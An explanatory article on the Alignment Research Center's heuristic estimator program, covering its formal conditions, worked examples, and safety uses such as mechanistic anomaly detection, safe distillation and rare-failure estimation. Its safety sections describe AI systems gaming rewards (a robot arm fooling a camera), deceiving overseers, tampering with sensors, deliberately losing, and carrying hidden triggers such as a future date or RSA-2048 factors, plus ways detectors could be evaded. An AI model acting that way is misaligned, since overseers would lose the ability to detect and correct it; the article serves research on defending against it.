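# Eric Neyman on ARC's heuristic estimator research program and its goals

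## What a heuristic estimator is

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has been looking for one since 2022. Its executive director, Paul Christiano, says ARC develops methods for "white-box analysis of neural networks", meaning analysis of a network's inner workings as well as its outputs. A neural network is a very long mathematical expression, so a good enough estimator could predict a network's behavior from its structure, without running it on many inputs.

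Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, has written several of its public explanations of the idea. He joined as an intern in 2022 and has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Columbia University, where he wrote his thesis on reasoning about uncertainty. He describes his work as a search for an algorithm that learns explanations of surprising behavior in neural networks. He also co-wrote the two papers that define the problem. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced the heuristic estimator in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried to specify how a reasonable one would behave in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024).

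### The presumption of independence

Suppose a small circuit takes three input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3). A quick way to guess how often the output is 1 is to go through the circuit gate by gate, keeping only the average value at each point. Each input averages 1/2, so multiplying gives 1/4 for both x1 AND x2 and x2 AND x3. Multiplying those gives 1/16 for the output. The true figure is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1.

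Neyman uses this circuit in a footnote to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), where he calls the gate-by-gate method mean propagation. The method makes an error at the last gate because it multiplies the averages of the circuit's two halves as if the halves were independent. Both halves depend on x2, so they tend to be 1 together.

The multiplication relies on what ARC calls the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as uncorrelated until an argument shows otherwise. The default guess for E[XY] is therefore E[X]·E[Y]. If someone points out the shared x2, that is an argument against the default, and the guess should change to 1/8.

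Number theorists often reason this way, and Christiano and colleagues take their main example from a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes below N, which grows without limit as N increases. Proving that there are infinitely many twin primes is much harder than making this one-line argument.

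The same reasoning gives the same count for pairs x and x + 1, which is absurd, since one of any two neighbors is even. For twin primes the known corrections are milder (if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too) and together raise the estimate by about 30%. The 2022 paper draws from this a distinction between two kinds of error. An estimate can miss by chance, as a run of coin flips can, or be overturned when somebody notices a relationship that the calculation left out. The probabilities from a heuristic argument measure only the first kind of error. For x and x + 1, the method assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many prime pairs, but the only one is 2 and 3.

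### The definition and a worked example

Y denotes the expression, and Π denotes a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ about it. The estimator's output is G(Y | Π), where G stands for "guesser". In 2022 the notation was an expectation sign with a tilde over it. The later paper dropped that notation to stress that a heuristic estimate resembles an expected value but isn't one. Both Y and the arguments are formal objects, written in a language that a program can read, and people don't have to be able to follow them.

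In a 2024 post for ARC that summarizes the second paper, Neyman illustrates the definition with Y, the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. The sensible guess for each digit before calculating any roots is 4.5, the average of 0 through 9. An argument here is a calculation of one of the digits, and G should respond to the calculations as follows.

| Arguments in Π | Calculation | G(Y \| Π) |
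|---|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| sixth digit of √101 is 5 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| also, sixth digit of √102 is 4 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
| all twenty digits | exact sum | 78 |

An argument can also give only partial information. A proof that the first digit is from 5 to 8 would raise the estimate of that digit from 4.5 to 6.5, and the estimate of the total to 92.

The first argument makes the estimate worse, moving it from 90 to 90.5, which is further from 78. The 2022 paper considers requiring every additional argument to bring G closer to the truth, but rejects the idea because a valid argument can, by bad luck, move even an ideal reasoner's estimate away from the truth. Someone can also choose arguments to mislead. If Y is a long sum and someone computes all of its positive terms and none of the negative ones, each step is correct, but the resulting estimate may be far too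 high. Christiano and colleagues list such cherry-picked arguments among the unsolved problems in their 2024 paper, and they are unsure whether G itself should have to detect the selection.

### Proofs, expectations and degrees of belief

Neyman compares the estimator to three more familiar things, the closest being a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects a purported proof of a mathematical statement. A proof checker does not look for proofs itself. Similarly, G only combines the arguments in Π, and its estimate is no more sophisticated than they are. But a proof checker establishes nothing about whether a statement is true until it receives a valid proof, while G always returns a number. Also, a single proof settles a question, whereas heuristic arguments can conflict, so G has to accept a set of them and weigh them together.

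Neyman next compares a heuristic estimator to conditional expectation, the average value of a random quantity once some event has occurred. The two are similar, but the sum of twenty particular digits isn't random. It is always 78, and only the amount of the calculation that someone has done varies.

For that reason Neyman thinks the best intuition comes from the subjective view of probability, on which a probability is an observer's degree of belief. Suppose I pick a number p at random between 0 and 1, mint a coin that lands heads with probability p, and flip it. The probability of heads is 1/2 for an observer who knows only this procedure, p for one who knows p, and 0 or 1 for one who saw the coin land. All three are correct given what each observer knows. G is meant to turn a state of knowledge about mathematics, written as Π, into a number, just as a sensible observer turns knowledge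 about the coin into a probability.

### Why the estimator remains hypothetical

It is easy to write a program that has the right inputs and outputs but gives inconsistent estimates. The 2022 paper describes one in which every argument is a proof that Y lies between two bounds, and the estimate is the midpoint of the tightest bounds so far. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and are too complicated for us to prove anything else about them. The program estimates AB as 1/2, though 1/4 would be reasonable. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so the four estimates add up to 2, even though the four products always add up to 1.

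Examples like this led ARC to state conditions that a reasonable G should meet. In his 2024 post for ARC, Neyman says two of them have "stood the test of time". Linearity means that estimates add up as the quantities do:

G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).

Respect for proofs means that any proof that Y ≥ 0 can be rewritten as a heuristic argument π such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π. This condition makes a heuristic estimator a generalization of a proof checker, because a proof that Y lies between two bounds also forces the estimate to lie between them.

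An estimator can satisfy these two conditions and still be bad. In his thesis, Neyman studied an algorithm for boolean circuits that satisfies both. It lists every constraint that linearity and respect for proofs put on the estimates, then uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find numbers that satisfy those constraints. But its estimates change when someone adds an argument that contains no information. The 2022 paper had already proposed further conditions, including that adding irrelevant arguments, or repeating or reordering arguments, should not change the estimate. Neyman and his coauthors knew of no estimator that met all the conditions. Their best attempt, which tracks the correlations identified in the arguments, often returned "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

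### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper was an attempt to find the missing condition. It starts from a fact about ideal Bayesian reasoners, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability: they cannot predict in which direction they will next change their minds. If they could, they would already have changed them. By analogy, a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The simplest formal version is called iterated estimation. For every expression Y, every set of arguments Π and every smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

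G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G is the estimate with all the arguments in hand, and the outer G is a guess at that estimate from fewer of them. In the digits example, let Π′ hold only the calculation for √101 and let Π hold the one for √102 as well. From Π′ the estimate of the sum is 90.5, so the best guess at what the estimate will be after one more digit should also be 90.5. (It turns out to be 90, but nothing in Π′ could show that.)

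The paper adds a related but stronger condition, error orthogonality. Roughly, G should estimate that the error in its estimate of Y is uncorrelated with its estimate of any other quantity X made from the same arguments or a subset of them. If the estimate of Y tended to be too low whenever the estimate of X was high, adding a small multiple of the X estimate to the Y estimate would improve it, and a good estimator would already include that correction.

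Both conditions are appealing, but neither helps much in finding G. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by having the program check whether the expression it is given has the form G(Y | Π), with the available arguments forming a subset Π′ of Π, and if so, return G(Y | Π′). The formula then holds, but the program handles every other expression as badly as before. Whether this trick is compatible with respect for proofs is an open question. Even the simplest equation that follows from either condition also has the code of G inside the expression, so it doesn't specify what G should return for a plain sum or product, which is where someone designing an estimator needs guidance.

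### Accuracy in place of self-reference

ARC's next move was to take out the outer G and put an ordinary average in its place. Choose a probability distribution D over expressions of some kind, and let X be a predictor, a number that one can compute from each expression. An estimator f is X-accurate if its error is uncorrelated with X across the distribution:

E[(Y − f(Y))·X] = 0, with Y drawn from D.

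The paper's toy case uses expressions of the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, with c₁ and c₂ drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, because its error, 2c₁, averages zero. But it is not c₁-accurate, because the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2 rather than zero. The estimator's coefficient on c₁ is zero when it should be 2, so adding 2c₁ makes it exact.

For a heuristic estimator, G(Y | Π) replaces f(Y), and each argument becomes a small program that runs on whichever Y comes up. When X = 1, the condition is that G's errors average zero over D. This is the counterpart of iterated estimation, but it doesn't nest one G inside another, and the special-casing trick no longer applies.

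Accuracy also makes precise what it means to combine arguments. Suppose one argument leads to the estimate X₁ and another to X₂. A merged estimate is accurate with respect to both if mixing in more of either can't improve it. Linear regression, the usual method of fitting a weighted sum to data, produces such an estimate, and the result is also accurate with respect to itself. The remaining work is to find the regression weights quickly and to check that the merged estimate makes sense. Christiano and colleagues tried this on two problems.

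### Products of normal variables

The first problem is to estimate the average product of n normally distributed variables with mean zero, given the covariance of each pair. It contains the hard part of estimating the average output of any circuit built from additions and multiplications, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

A theorem that Isserlis published in 1918 gives the exact answer as a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. There are three terms for four variables, Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃, and 654,729,075 for twenty. Adding up only some of the terms gives a natural partial estimate, and some partial sums can be computed quickly even though they contain a huge number of terms. For example, if variables 1 to 4 pair only among themselves, 5 to 8 likewise, and so on, the sum of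 all 3^(n/4) such terms factors into n/4 brackets of three terms each.

When two easily computed partial sums are merged by regression over covariances drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the weights depend on how many pairings the sums share. Counting these pairings can be very hard. Christiano and colleagues prove this using 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of three-variable clauses. Given such a list, they construct one partial sum from the possible values of the variables and another from the seven ways of satisfying each clause. The shared pairings then correspond one to one to the solutions. An algorithm that found the regression weights would therefore count the solutions of any 3SAT problem. This is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, and computer scientists do not expect a fast method for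 that.

This result rules out only exact merges that are weighted sums of the two estimates. It is a conjecture that no efficient and accurate merge of any kind exists. Approximate merging works in many cases, by drawing random pairings from one set and checking how many belong to the other, but it can take exponentially many draws when the two estimates nearly coincide. A modified form of regression would probably avoid this, but would lose accuracy with respect to itself. Still, the problem is about as simple as hard estimation problems get, so a condition that causes this much trouble here is a doubtful guide to neural networks.

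### The permanent of a matrix

The permanent of a square matrix is the sum, over every way of choosing one entry from each row and each column, of the product of the chosen entries. It is the determinant without the minus signs, and much harder to compute. The presumption of independence gives three quick estimates of it:

- the row estimate, (n!/nⁿ) times the product of the row sums;
- the column estimate, (n!/nⁿ) times the product of the column sums;
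- the whole-matrix estimate, (n!/n²ⁿ) times the nth power of the sum of all the entries.

The regression weights are easy to find over matrices with independent standard normal entries. The merge adds the row and column estimates with positive weight and subtracts a multiple of the whole-matrix estimate. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the whole-matrix estimate is slightly above 0, so the merged estimate is negative, even though a matrix with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

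Neyman accepts that an estimator with few arguments will produce bad estimates. He is bothered that there is no good way to correct this one once somebody points out that the entries are nonnegative. One could return a fixed constant for every nonnegative matrix and keep the regression for the rest. With suitable numbers this might even pass the accuracy tests, but it would discard all three estimates in the cases where they are most useful.

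For nonnegative matrices, a more natural way to merge the row and column estimates is to multiply them and divide by the whole-matrix estimate. The whole-matrix estimate ignores the rule that the chosen entries must come from different rows and different columns. Dividing the row estimate by it gives a correction factor for the rows, and dividing the column estimate by it gives one for the columns. Multiplying the whole-matrix estimate by both factors yields the formula. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), the row, column and whole-matrix estimates are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the merged estimate is 0 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0, which is the true permanent. For the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the merged estimate is 0.5, but the permanent is 1. The merged estimate is never negative for nonnegative matrices. However, it is not accurate, in the technical sense, over any natural distribution that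 ARC knows of. Accuracy concerns what happens when one adds a bit more of a predictor, but this estimate makes its corrections by multiplying.

So in this case the condition rules out the estimate a thoughtful person would choose. The paper also objects, perhaps more fundamentally, that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. G is supposed to work from a state of knowledge about one particular expression, and there is no obvious population of similar expressions to average over.

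### Modeling activations, and a change of word

The 2024 paper rejects accuracy as the missing condition but offers no replacement. Neyman and his coauthors still think that a good estimator, if one exists, would satisfy some formal version of the principle that its errors are unpredictable. They find it plausible that such a condition, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would be enough to single out reasonable behavior.

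By the time the paper appeared, ARC had mostly moved on to another approach. According to the post, the organization had spent 2024 on activation modeling, which means learning a coherent statistical description of a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it runs. Such a description works like G with the arguments already filled in, so it takes a quantity and returns an estimate. The intended uses stayed the same, including estimating how often a model does something rare but catastrophic.

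ARC's vocabulary also changed, from "heuristic" estimates in the 2022 paper to "mechanistic" ones in *Competing with sampling*. Neyman says that, in his own view, the newer word conveys the goal slightly better. Christiano's *returning to arc* (2026) uses it too. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Neyman gives an example of how a mechanistic estimate should differ from one based on sampling. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output over all n-bit inputs is 0, but the estimator then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Anyone relying on random sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 for large n, because it has found no reason in the network's structure why the other inputs should resemble those hundred. If the network really does always output 1, Neyman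 believes that there is a short explanation for this, and the estimator should answer 1 only after finding it.

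## What the estimates are meant to do for AI safety

People who train an AI with rewards can reward only what they observe. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a short talk, Neyman (2023) described a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. A second camera at a different angle would have shown that it wasn't. For more capable systems, the equivalent of a second camera is better oversight, perhaps with other AIs helping to check the work.

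Neyman has some sympathy for the common view that better oversight will be enough, but thinks this is far from guaranteed, because a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to deliberately exploit loopholes in the oversight. If it succeeded, its overseers would see the same thing as if it had done the task properly. Neyman argues that the AI's internal activations should still differ, since working out how to do a task probably involves different computations from working out how to deceive the people checking it. He presented this as an intuition, without experimental evidence.

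A simple way to use activations would be to record them on inputs where the model behaves well and flag any new input that produces unusual ones. Neyman objects that this gives every direction in activation space the same weight, though some directions affect behavior far more than others. It also works best when the warning sign is a weighted sum of activations, but the real sign might be something like the product of three of them. He would rather use a heuristic argument to find the features that explain why the model does well, then look for outliers in those features.

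### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Neyman's 2024 post for ARC turns this idea into a procedure. Let M be a network, D the distribution of its training inputs, and L(x, M(x)) the loss, a score of how bad M's output on x is. Training has made the average loss low. Without any arguments, G has no information about M's structure, so it should estimate a high loss, as it would for a network with random weights. The first step is to find arguments Π that bring this estimate down, so that

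G(E[L(x, M(x))] | Π), with x drawn from D,

is low. Π then explains why M does well in training. Now suppose that M also gets a low loss on a new input x*. The second step is to calculate

G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π).

The estimate shows whether the reasons in Π are enough to predict the model's actual loss on x*, which anyone can find by running the model. If G returns a low number, those reasons are enough, but a high number means that M did well on x* for some other reason and that x* counts as a mechanistic anomaly.

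In Neyman's example, M is a financial assistant that buys stocks and moves money between bank accounts. In training it gets a low loss by making good financial decisions, but on x* it does so by laundering money in a way that L doesn't detect. An explanation based on good financial decisions doesn't account for a low loss on x*, so G's estimate stays high, and the mismatch with the actual loss raises an alarm.

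In an older ARC illustration, from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, cameras watch a diamond in a vault. The problem is to tell when the diamond stays in the vault and when it only appears to because somebody has tampered with the cameras. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher whose critical posts ARC recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, uses the vault to argue that the method would raise false alarms. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and saves the diamond. The AI has done its job honestly, but it's hard to see how a detector could treat this as the usual reason for the diamond's safety and still treat camera tampering as unusual.

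According to Matolcsi, his colleagues agreed that something as outlandish as the nanobots would probably trigger a false alarm. He suspected that a new type of drill might also trigger one, while others expected false alarms to be much rarer. ARC's proposed remedy relies on a difference between tampering and honest work. Deleting half of the AI's actions from a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Deleting half of an honest defense may let the robber win, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi thinks this is clever, but it fails if the robber is the one tampering. Deleting half the actions of an honest AI that defends every camera would leave some cameras exposed, and the resulting contradiction would count against the AI. ARC had no solution to this when he wrote.

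The method could also miss real betrayals. Matolcsi considers a model that behaves well in training because good behavior helps it gain power, and later betrays its developers because betrayal now helps it gain power. In a sense, it has the same reason both times. If Π included this motive, G might well predict the model's success at deceiving its overseers, and there would be no alarm. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to avoid false alarms could therefore miss the betrayal. Matolcsi doesn't rule out a definition that avoids both errors, but he never understood why ARC expected one to exist.

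In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many simpler detectors that use a model's internal features to flag inputs that differ from those in training. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. These detectors did not use a heuristic explanation of the model's good performance, so the results are better evidence of how difficult the problem is than of whether Neyman's proposal would work.

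By 2026, ARC had mostly deprioritized anomaly detection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer writes that nobody has yet stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence for it. He speaks only for himself and says that many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Neyman's two formulas are consistent with Winer's claim, because they use an estimator that nobody has and don't specify which Π to use when several would explain the low training loss. Matolcsi's objections about false alarms and missed betrayals both depend on that choice.

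### Safe distillation

Distillation means training a fast model to imitate a slow one. Suppose that people trust the slow model s but not the fast model f, although the two give similar outputs in training. On a new input x* they want the output of s, but s takes too long to run. They could run f and hope that it still agrees with s. Neyman's alternative is to find arguments Π that explain the agreement in training, meaning that

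G(E[‖f(x) − s(x)‖²] | Π), with x drawn from D,

is low. They then run f on x*, keep a full record of its computation, and calculate

G(s(x*) | Π, record of f on x*).

If the reason for the agreement still holds on x*, this estimate will be close to f(x*). If not, the estimate may differ from f(x*), which serves as a warning, and may be closer to the output of s, which makes it useful as a substitute answer. With a trusted model, failure means any disagreement with s, so there is no need to decide whether nanobots are a "usual reason".

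Matolcsi agrees that this makes the question clearer, but doubts that the question becomes easier to answer. Suppose f is a very good chess program and s is the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by searching through every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move. To explain why, and to detect when f is losing on purpose, ARC would apparently have to match parts of f's network to parts of an enormous search, and Matolcsi can't imagine what such a match would look like. He is nearly as pessimistic about more realistic pairs, where f answers immediately and s reasons at length or searches the web. He accepts that predicting s could be possible in principle, because f was solving the same problems and may already contain the information needed.

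### Low probability estimation

Some failures are too rare to show up in testing but could become common once conditions change. Neyman's colleague Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might spot an inconsistency and keep behaving well. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that testers can't guess, such as the name of the president. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of these articles would convince the model, but a good estimator could detect the danger from that tiny probability without anyone having to find a convincing article.

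In Neyman's version, a catastrophe detector C returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The probability of catastrophe is the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D. Given arguments Π that explain how M and C work, the estimate is

G(E[C(M(x))] | Π).

G could also estimate whether M's output on a particular input is catastrophic, given a record of M's computation on that input. This would help if C is too slow to run on every output.

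Neyman shows the possible savings with an example in ARC's *Competing with sampling*. Suppose that C returns 1 only when an output meets three conditions, that each condition holds for one input in a million, and that the structure of M and D shows the three to be independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this by random sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million altogether, and understanding the structure of the conditions might reduce that number further. Neyman calls the example simplistic because he expects the structure in real networks to be far more complicated.

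The saving depends on the conditions being independent. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi (2025) imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts, the probability of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹² if they are independent, but 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 25 million times higher, if they always occur together. The correlation may exist only in the prompts that people write, in which case examining the model alone would not reveal it.

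ARC answers that an estimate needs to include only the correlations the model itself has learned. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but it means the estimates may be of little use for predicting how often ordinary misbehavior will occur after release. He also says he never understood what it means for an estimate to contain as much information as the model does. His test case is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is impossible because there are so many unlikely routes to that ending.

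### Early experiments on rare outputs

ARC tested the idea on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton replaced the catastrophe with a harmless event, in which the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters. For each model and distribution, they tested 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured using 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so random sampling would almost always return zero.

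The method closest to ARC's ideas splits each sample's activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and presumes that the parts are independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token more likely, samples from those, and reweights the results to correct for the search.

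Matolcsi calls this a negative result for ARC's methods, and Hilton likewise says that methods that don't examine a model's internals currently perform better. ARC is continuing because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behavior, so it will probably fail when those inputs are very hard to find, a case the experiments didn't include. The experiments also tested only a limited form of ARC's idea, which used just the last layer's activations.

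Later work on the same task found that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily different errors are weighted. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that ARC's method tends to overestimate rare events because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Their own method also works with activations, but reaches the rare event through a series of more likely steps. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, ARC's method could do better. Someone checking a model for catastrophic behavior might well prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

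### A training scheme that combines the uses

Neyman's 2025 post for ARC combines anomaly detection and low probability estimation in one plan. It starts with a catastrophe detector C, which could be a group of GPT-5 instances that carefully investigate each output of the model M. An adversary then searches for an input distribution D that maximizes the average of C(M(x)), while training adjusts M to minimize it. Neyman considers this a good starting point for aligning a model, but sees two main problems. Catastrophes may be too rare for sampling to measure the average, and a model smarter than C could learn to fool it.

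Low probability estimation is meant to solve the measurement problem, and anomaly detection is meant to stop the model from fooling C. Let A(x) be 1 when C labels the output safe for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. The adversary now tries to maximize, and training tries to minimize,

E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}], with x drawn from D.

The quantity inside the brackets is 0 only when the output looks safe for the usual reason. A model that learned to fool C would gain nothing, because it would set off A instead. For this to work, C has to be good enough that M can't fool it without deliberately reasoning about how to do so, because A is supposed to detect that reasoning.

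Some dangers may be too improbable for this training to remove. Matolcsi repeats an example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number extremely hard to factor. Any distribution the adversary can write down explicitly will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would then be too small for its effect on training to be distinguishable from noise.

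Neyman notes the same problem and says the adversary must be able to use distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. Hilton similarly suggests specifying a distribution by a property its inputs must have, without being able to produce any of them. An estimator that could work with "inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048" would avoid the tiny probability. However, it would have to work where random sampling can't be used, which is a stronger requirement than ARC's since-adopted goal of matching the accuracy of sampling. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out solution.

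Matolcsi also worries that training M against an inaccurate estimate could teach it to exploit the estimator's errors instead of becoming safer. Winer accordingly says the estimator must hold up under adversarial pressure. His 2026 version of the plan still estimates catastrophe and trains against that estimate, but lists anomaly detection as optional. Without it, the scheme depends much more on a C that the model can't fool. Winer says ARC has recently spent very little time on what it should align models to, which he considers the most neglected part of its agenda.

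### Explanations that a program can read

All of these uses need an explanation of the network that is complete enough for G to make good estimates. Neyman expects that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. He accepts this because the explanation is for G, which is an algorithm. Most interpretability research, by contrast, aims to give people a partial understanding of a network. This can be useful, but a rare failure might depend on the part left out.

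Neyman also argues in his 2024 post for ARC that current interpretability methods tend to rely on strong assumptions about how networks represent information. One is the linear representation hypothesis, under which concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations. For the most part, the methods also work only where people can understand the network's concepts.

Formal verification means proving that a network has some property, which doesn't require anyone to understand the network. But ARC believes that proving tight bounds on the interesting behavior of large networks is infeasible. Heuristic arguments don't have to establish anything with certainty, so Neyman hopes that short ones (about as large as the model) exist for large models even where no short proof does.

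However, people couldn't check such an explanation by reading it, so Hilton proposes to judge it by how well it lets an algorithm estimate quantities such as the probability of a rare output. This gives interpretability research a measurable target, though for very rare events, finding the true answer for comparison can take a lot of computation.

An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi's objections put less weight on the particular uses. Speaking personally, the researcher counted false alarms and estimates obscured by noise among the most serious objections, but said the best case for the program rests on an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks. Anomaly detection and low probability estimation help test and refine the plan, and ARC may revise them. The researcher expects a working framework to be useful for something,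 for much the same reason that a complete mechanistic understanding of a network would be. Matolcsi agreed that the framework would be exciting in itself, but replied that even this goal probably requires ARC to deal with facts that networks learn from data.

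## The goal of matching random sampling, and results so far

Before 2025, ARC was trying to produce mechanistic estimates without a benchmark for when one was good enough. Its new goal is for a mechanistic estimate to be at least as accurate as random sampling given the same computing time. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, Neyman calls this goal a significant step forward because it provides a benchmark. Researchers can check whether an estimate meets the benchmark with a proof or an experiment, and meeting it would help them estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe. Neyman credits the change of goal with most of ARC's progress in 2025, the fastest he had seen since his internship in 2022.

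### The matching sampling principle

Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ that takes n random bits x and outputs a number. In the safety application, M_θ would include the catastrophe detector, and a generative model could turn the random bits into realistic inputs. Random sampling runs M_θ on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the results, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs and an expected squared error of 1/10,000 of the variance.

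Neyman's first version of the principle says that every architecture M has an estimator G, and that every θ has an explanation π of length at most O(|θ|), or a constant times the size of the network. For every ε > 0, G(θ, π, ε) must meet three conditions:

- it runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), the time that sampling takes up to a constant factor;
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)];
- it is mechanistic.

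This version has a loophole, because π could simply state the average output and G could copy it. Neyman's repair relies on the idea that an estimator that understands a network should be able to answer many questions about it. He gives the network a second input c, called the context, and asks G for the average over x when c is random. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

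A context of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so a short π can't list all the answers. The condition requires accuracy only on average over c because some contexts may be extremely hard. For example, c could be a program that M_θ runs, and π can't describe the structure of a program that nobody has chosen yet.

### What counts as mechanistic

Without the third condition the principle would be trivial, since random sampling meets the other two on average. Neyman informally defines a mechanistic estimator as one that deduces the average from the network's structure, whereas sampling infers it from observed outputs. In his example of a hundred outputs of 1, sampling therefore gives an estimate of 1, and the mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ. His rough test is whether the algorithm avoids random sampling, though he says this isn't entirely correct.

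Winer gives an example of a mechanistic estimator that uses random choices. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 when i has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. Suppose we want its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, and check 1,000 of them at random. If 600 give +1 and 400 give −1, sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones and estimates the average as 200/1,000, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimator can use the same 1,000 values but presume that λ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that its values are uncorrelated. The unchecked numbers then contribute zero, and the estimate is 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002.

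Winer applies the same rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume they are correlated in general. He thinks this could help with deceptive models, because the estimator never assumes that a component will keep behaving as it has so far.

### Why matching sampling should be possible

Random samples are usually representative, so it isn't obvious that an estimator could work without them. Neyman considers a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is 0.49, although mean propagation suggests 0.5. The gap is too large to be a coincidence, and sampling can detect it with about 10,000 runs. He argues that some structure must explain the gap, and that an estimator can use this structure.

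One possibility is that different gates reuse the same inputs, as in Neyman's three-bit circuit. If π describes this reuse, G can correct its estimate without running the circuit. Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. If π lists those bits, G can run the circuit once for each setting and get the exact answer, with about a tenth of the runs needed to detect the gap by sampling.

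The advantage is smaller if G has time for only 512 runs. It can check half of the settings and presume that the rest average 0.5. If the outputs for the 1,024 settings are like independent coin flips, the expected squared error is about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for sampling. Neyman asks only that G match sampling in general, because a quantity may depend on many effectively random computations, and an explanation can't replace the ones G has no time to do. Trained networks have much more structure, so he expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to beat sampling substantially on them, except when ε is tiny.

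### Building the explanation during training

The principle is only that a suitable explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. Neyman therefore gives a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ = T(s), where s includes the initial weights and the random choices of training data. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces π = E(s), with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)). E can follow the training process and add to the explanation as structure forms in the network. The error condition is the same as before, but averaged over s as well as c. If E took as long as T, training and explaining the network would take twice as long as training alone, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

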